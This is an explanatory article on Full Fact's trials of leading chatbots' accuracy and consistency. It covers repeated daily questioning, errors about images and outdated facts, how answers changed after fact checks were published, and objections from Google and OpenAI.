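Checking an answer once can't show whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project in which the UK fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then examined the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They assessed whether the answers were accurate and consistent, and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty, recognised when information might be out of date and gave balanced answers on political subjects.

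Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A checker that splits answers into separate claims can easily miss this last kind of error, because a claim may be impossible to judge without its location. For example, "Patients pay for prescriptions" is true in England but false in Wales.

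In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about online rumours just before publishing its fact checks and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Most of the errors involved images or videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window that several models called real.

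Publishing a fact check often changed the models' answers. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected their answers, and Grok no longer attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. But Grok's new answer included the false claim that he was not the mayor. He took office in January 2026, so outdated training text could explain the error, though Full Fact does not establish the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated both before and after the fact check.

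An evaluator has to compare flags with the exact answer in which the model made them, because a later answer may contain different errors. Once someone publishes a correction, a chatbot with web search may get the question right only because it found that correction, and it could be just as unreliable about the next rumour.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI argued that the trial did not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience, and that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the original images affected the results. Full Fact responded that it can't tell which versions people are using in apps or online. The errors it recorded are real, but they may not show how often the chatbots most people use would make them.
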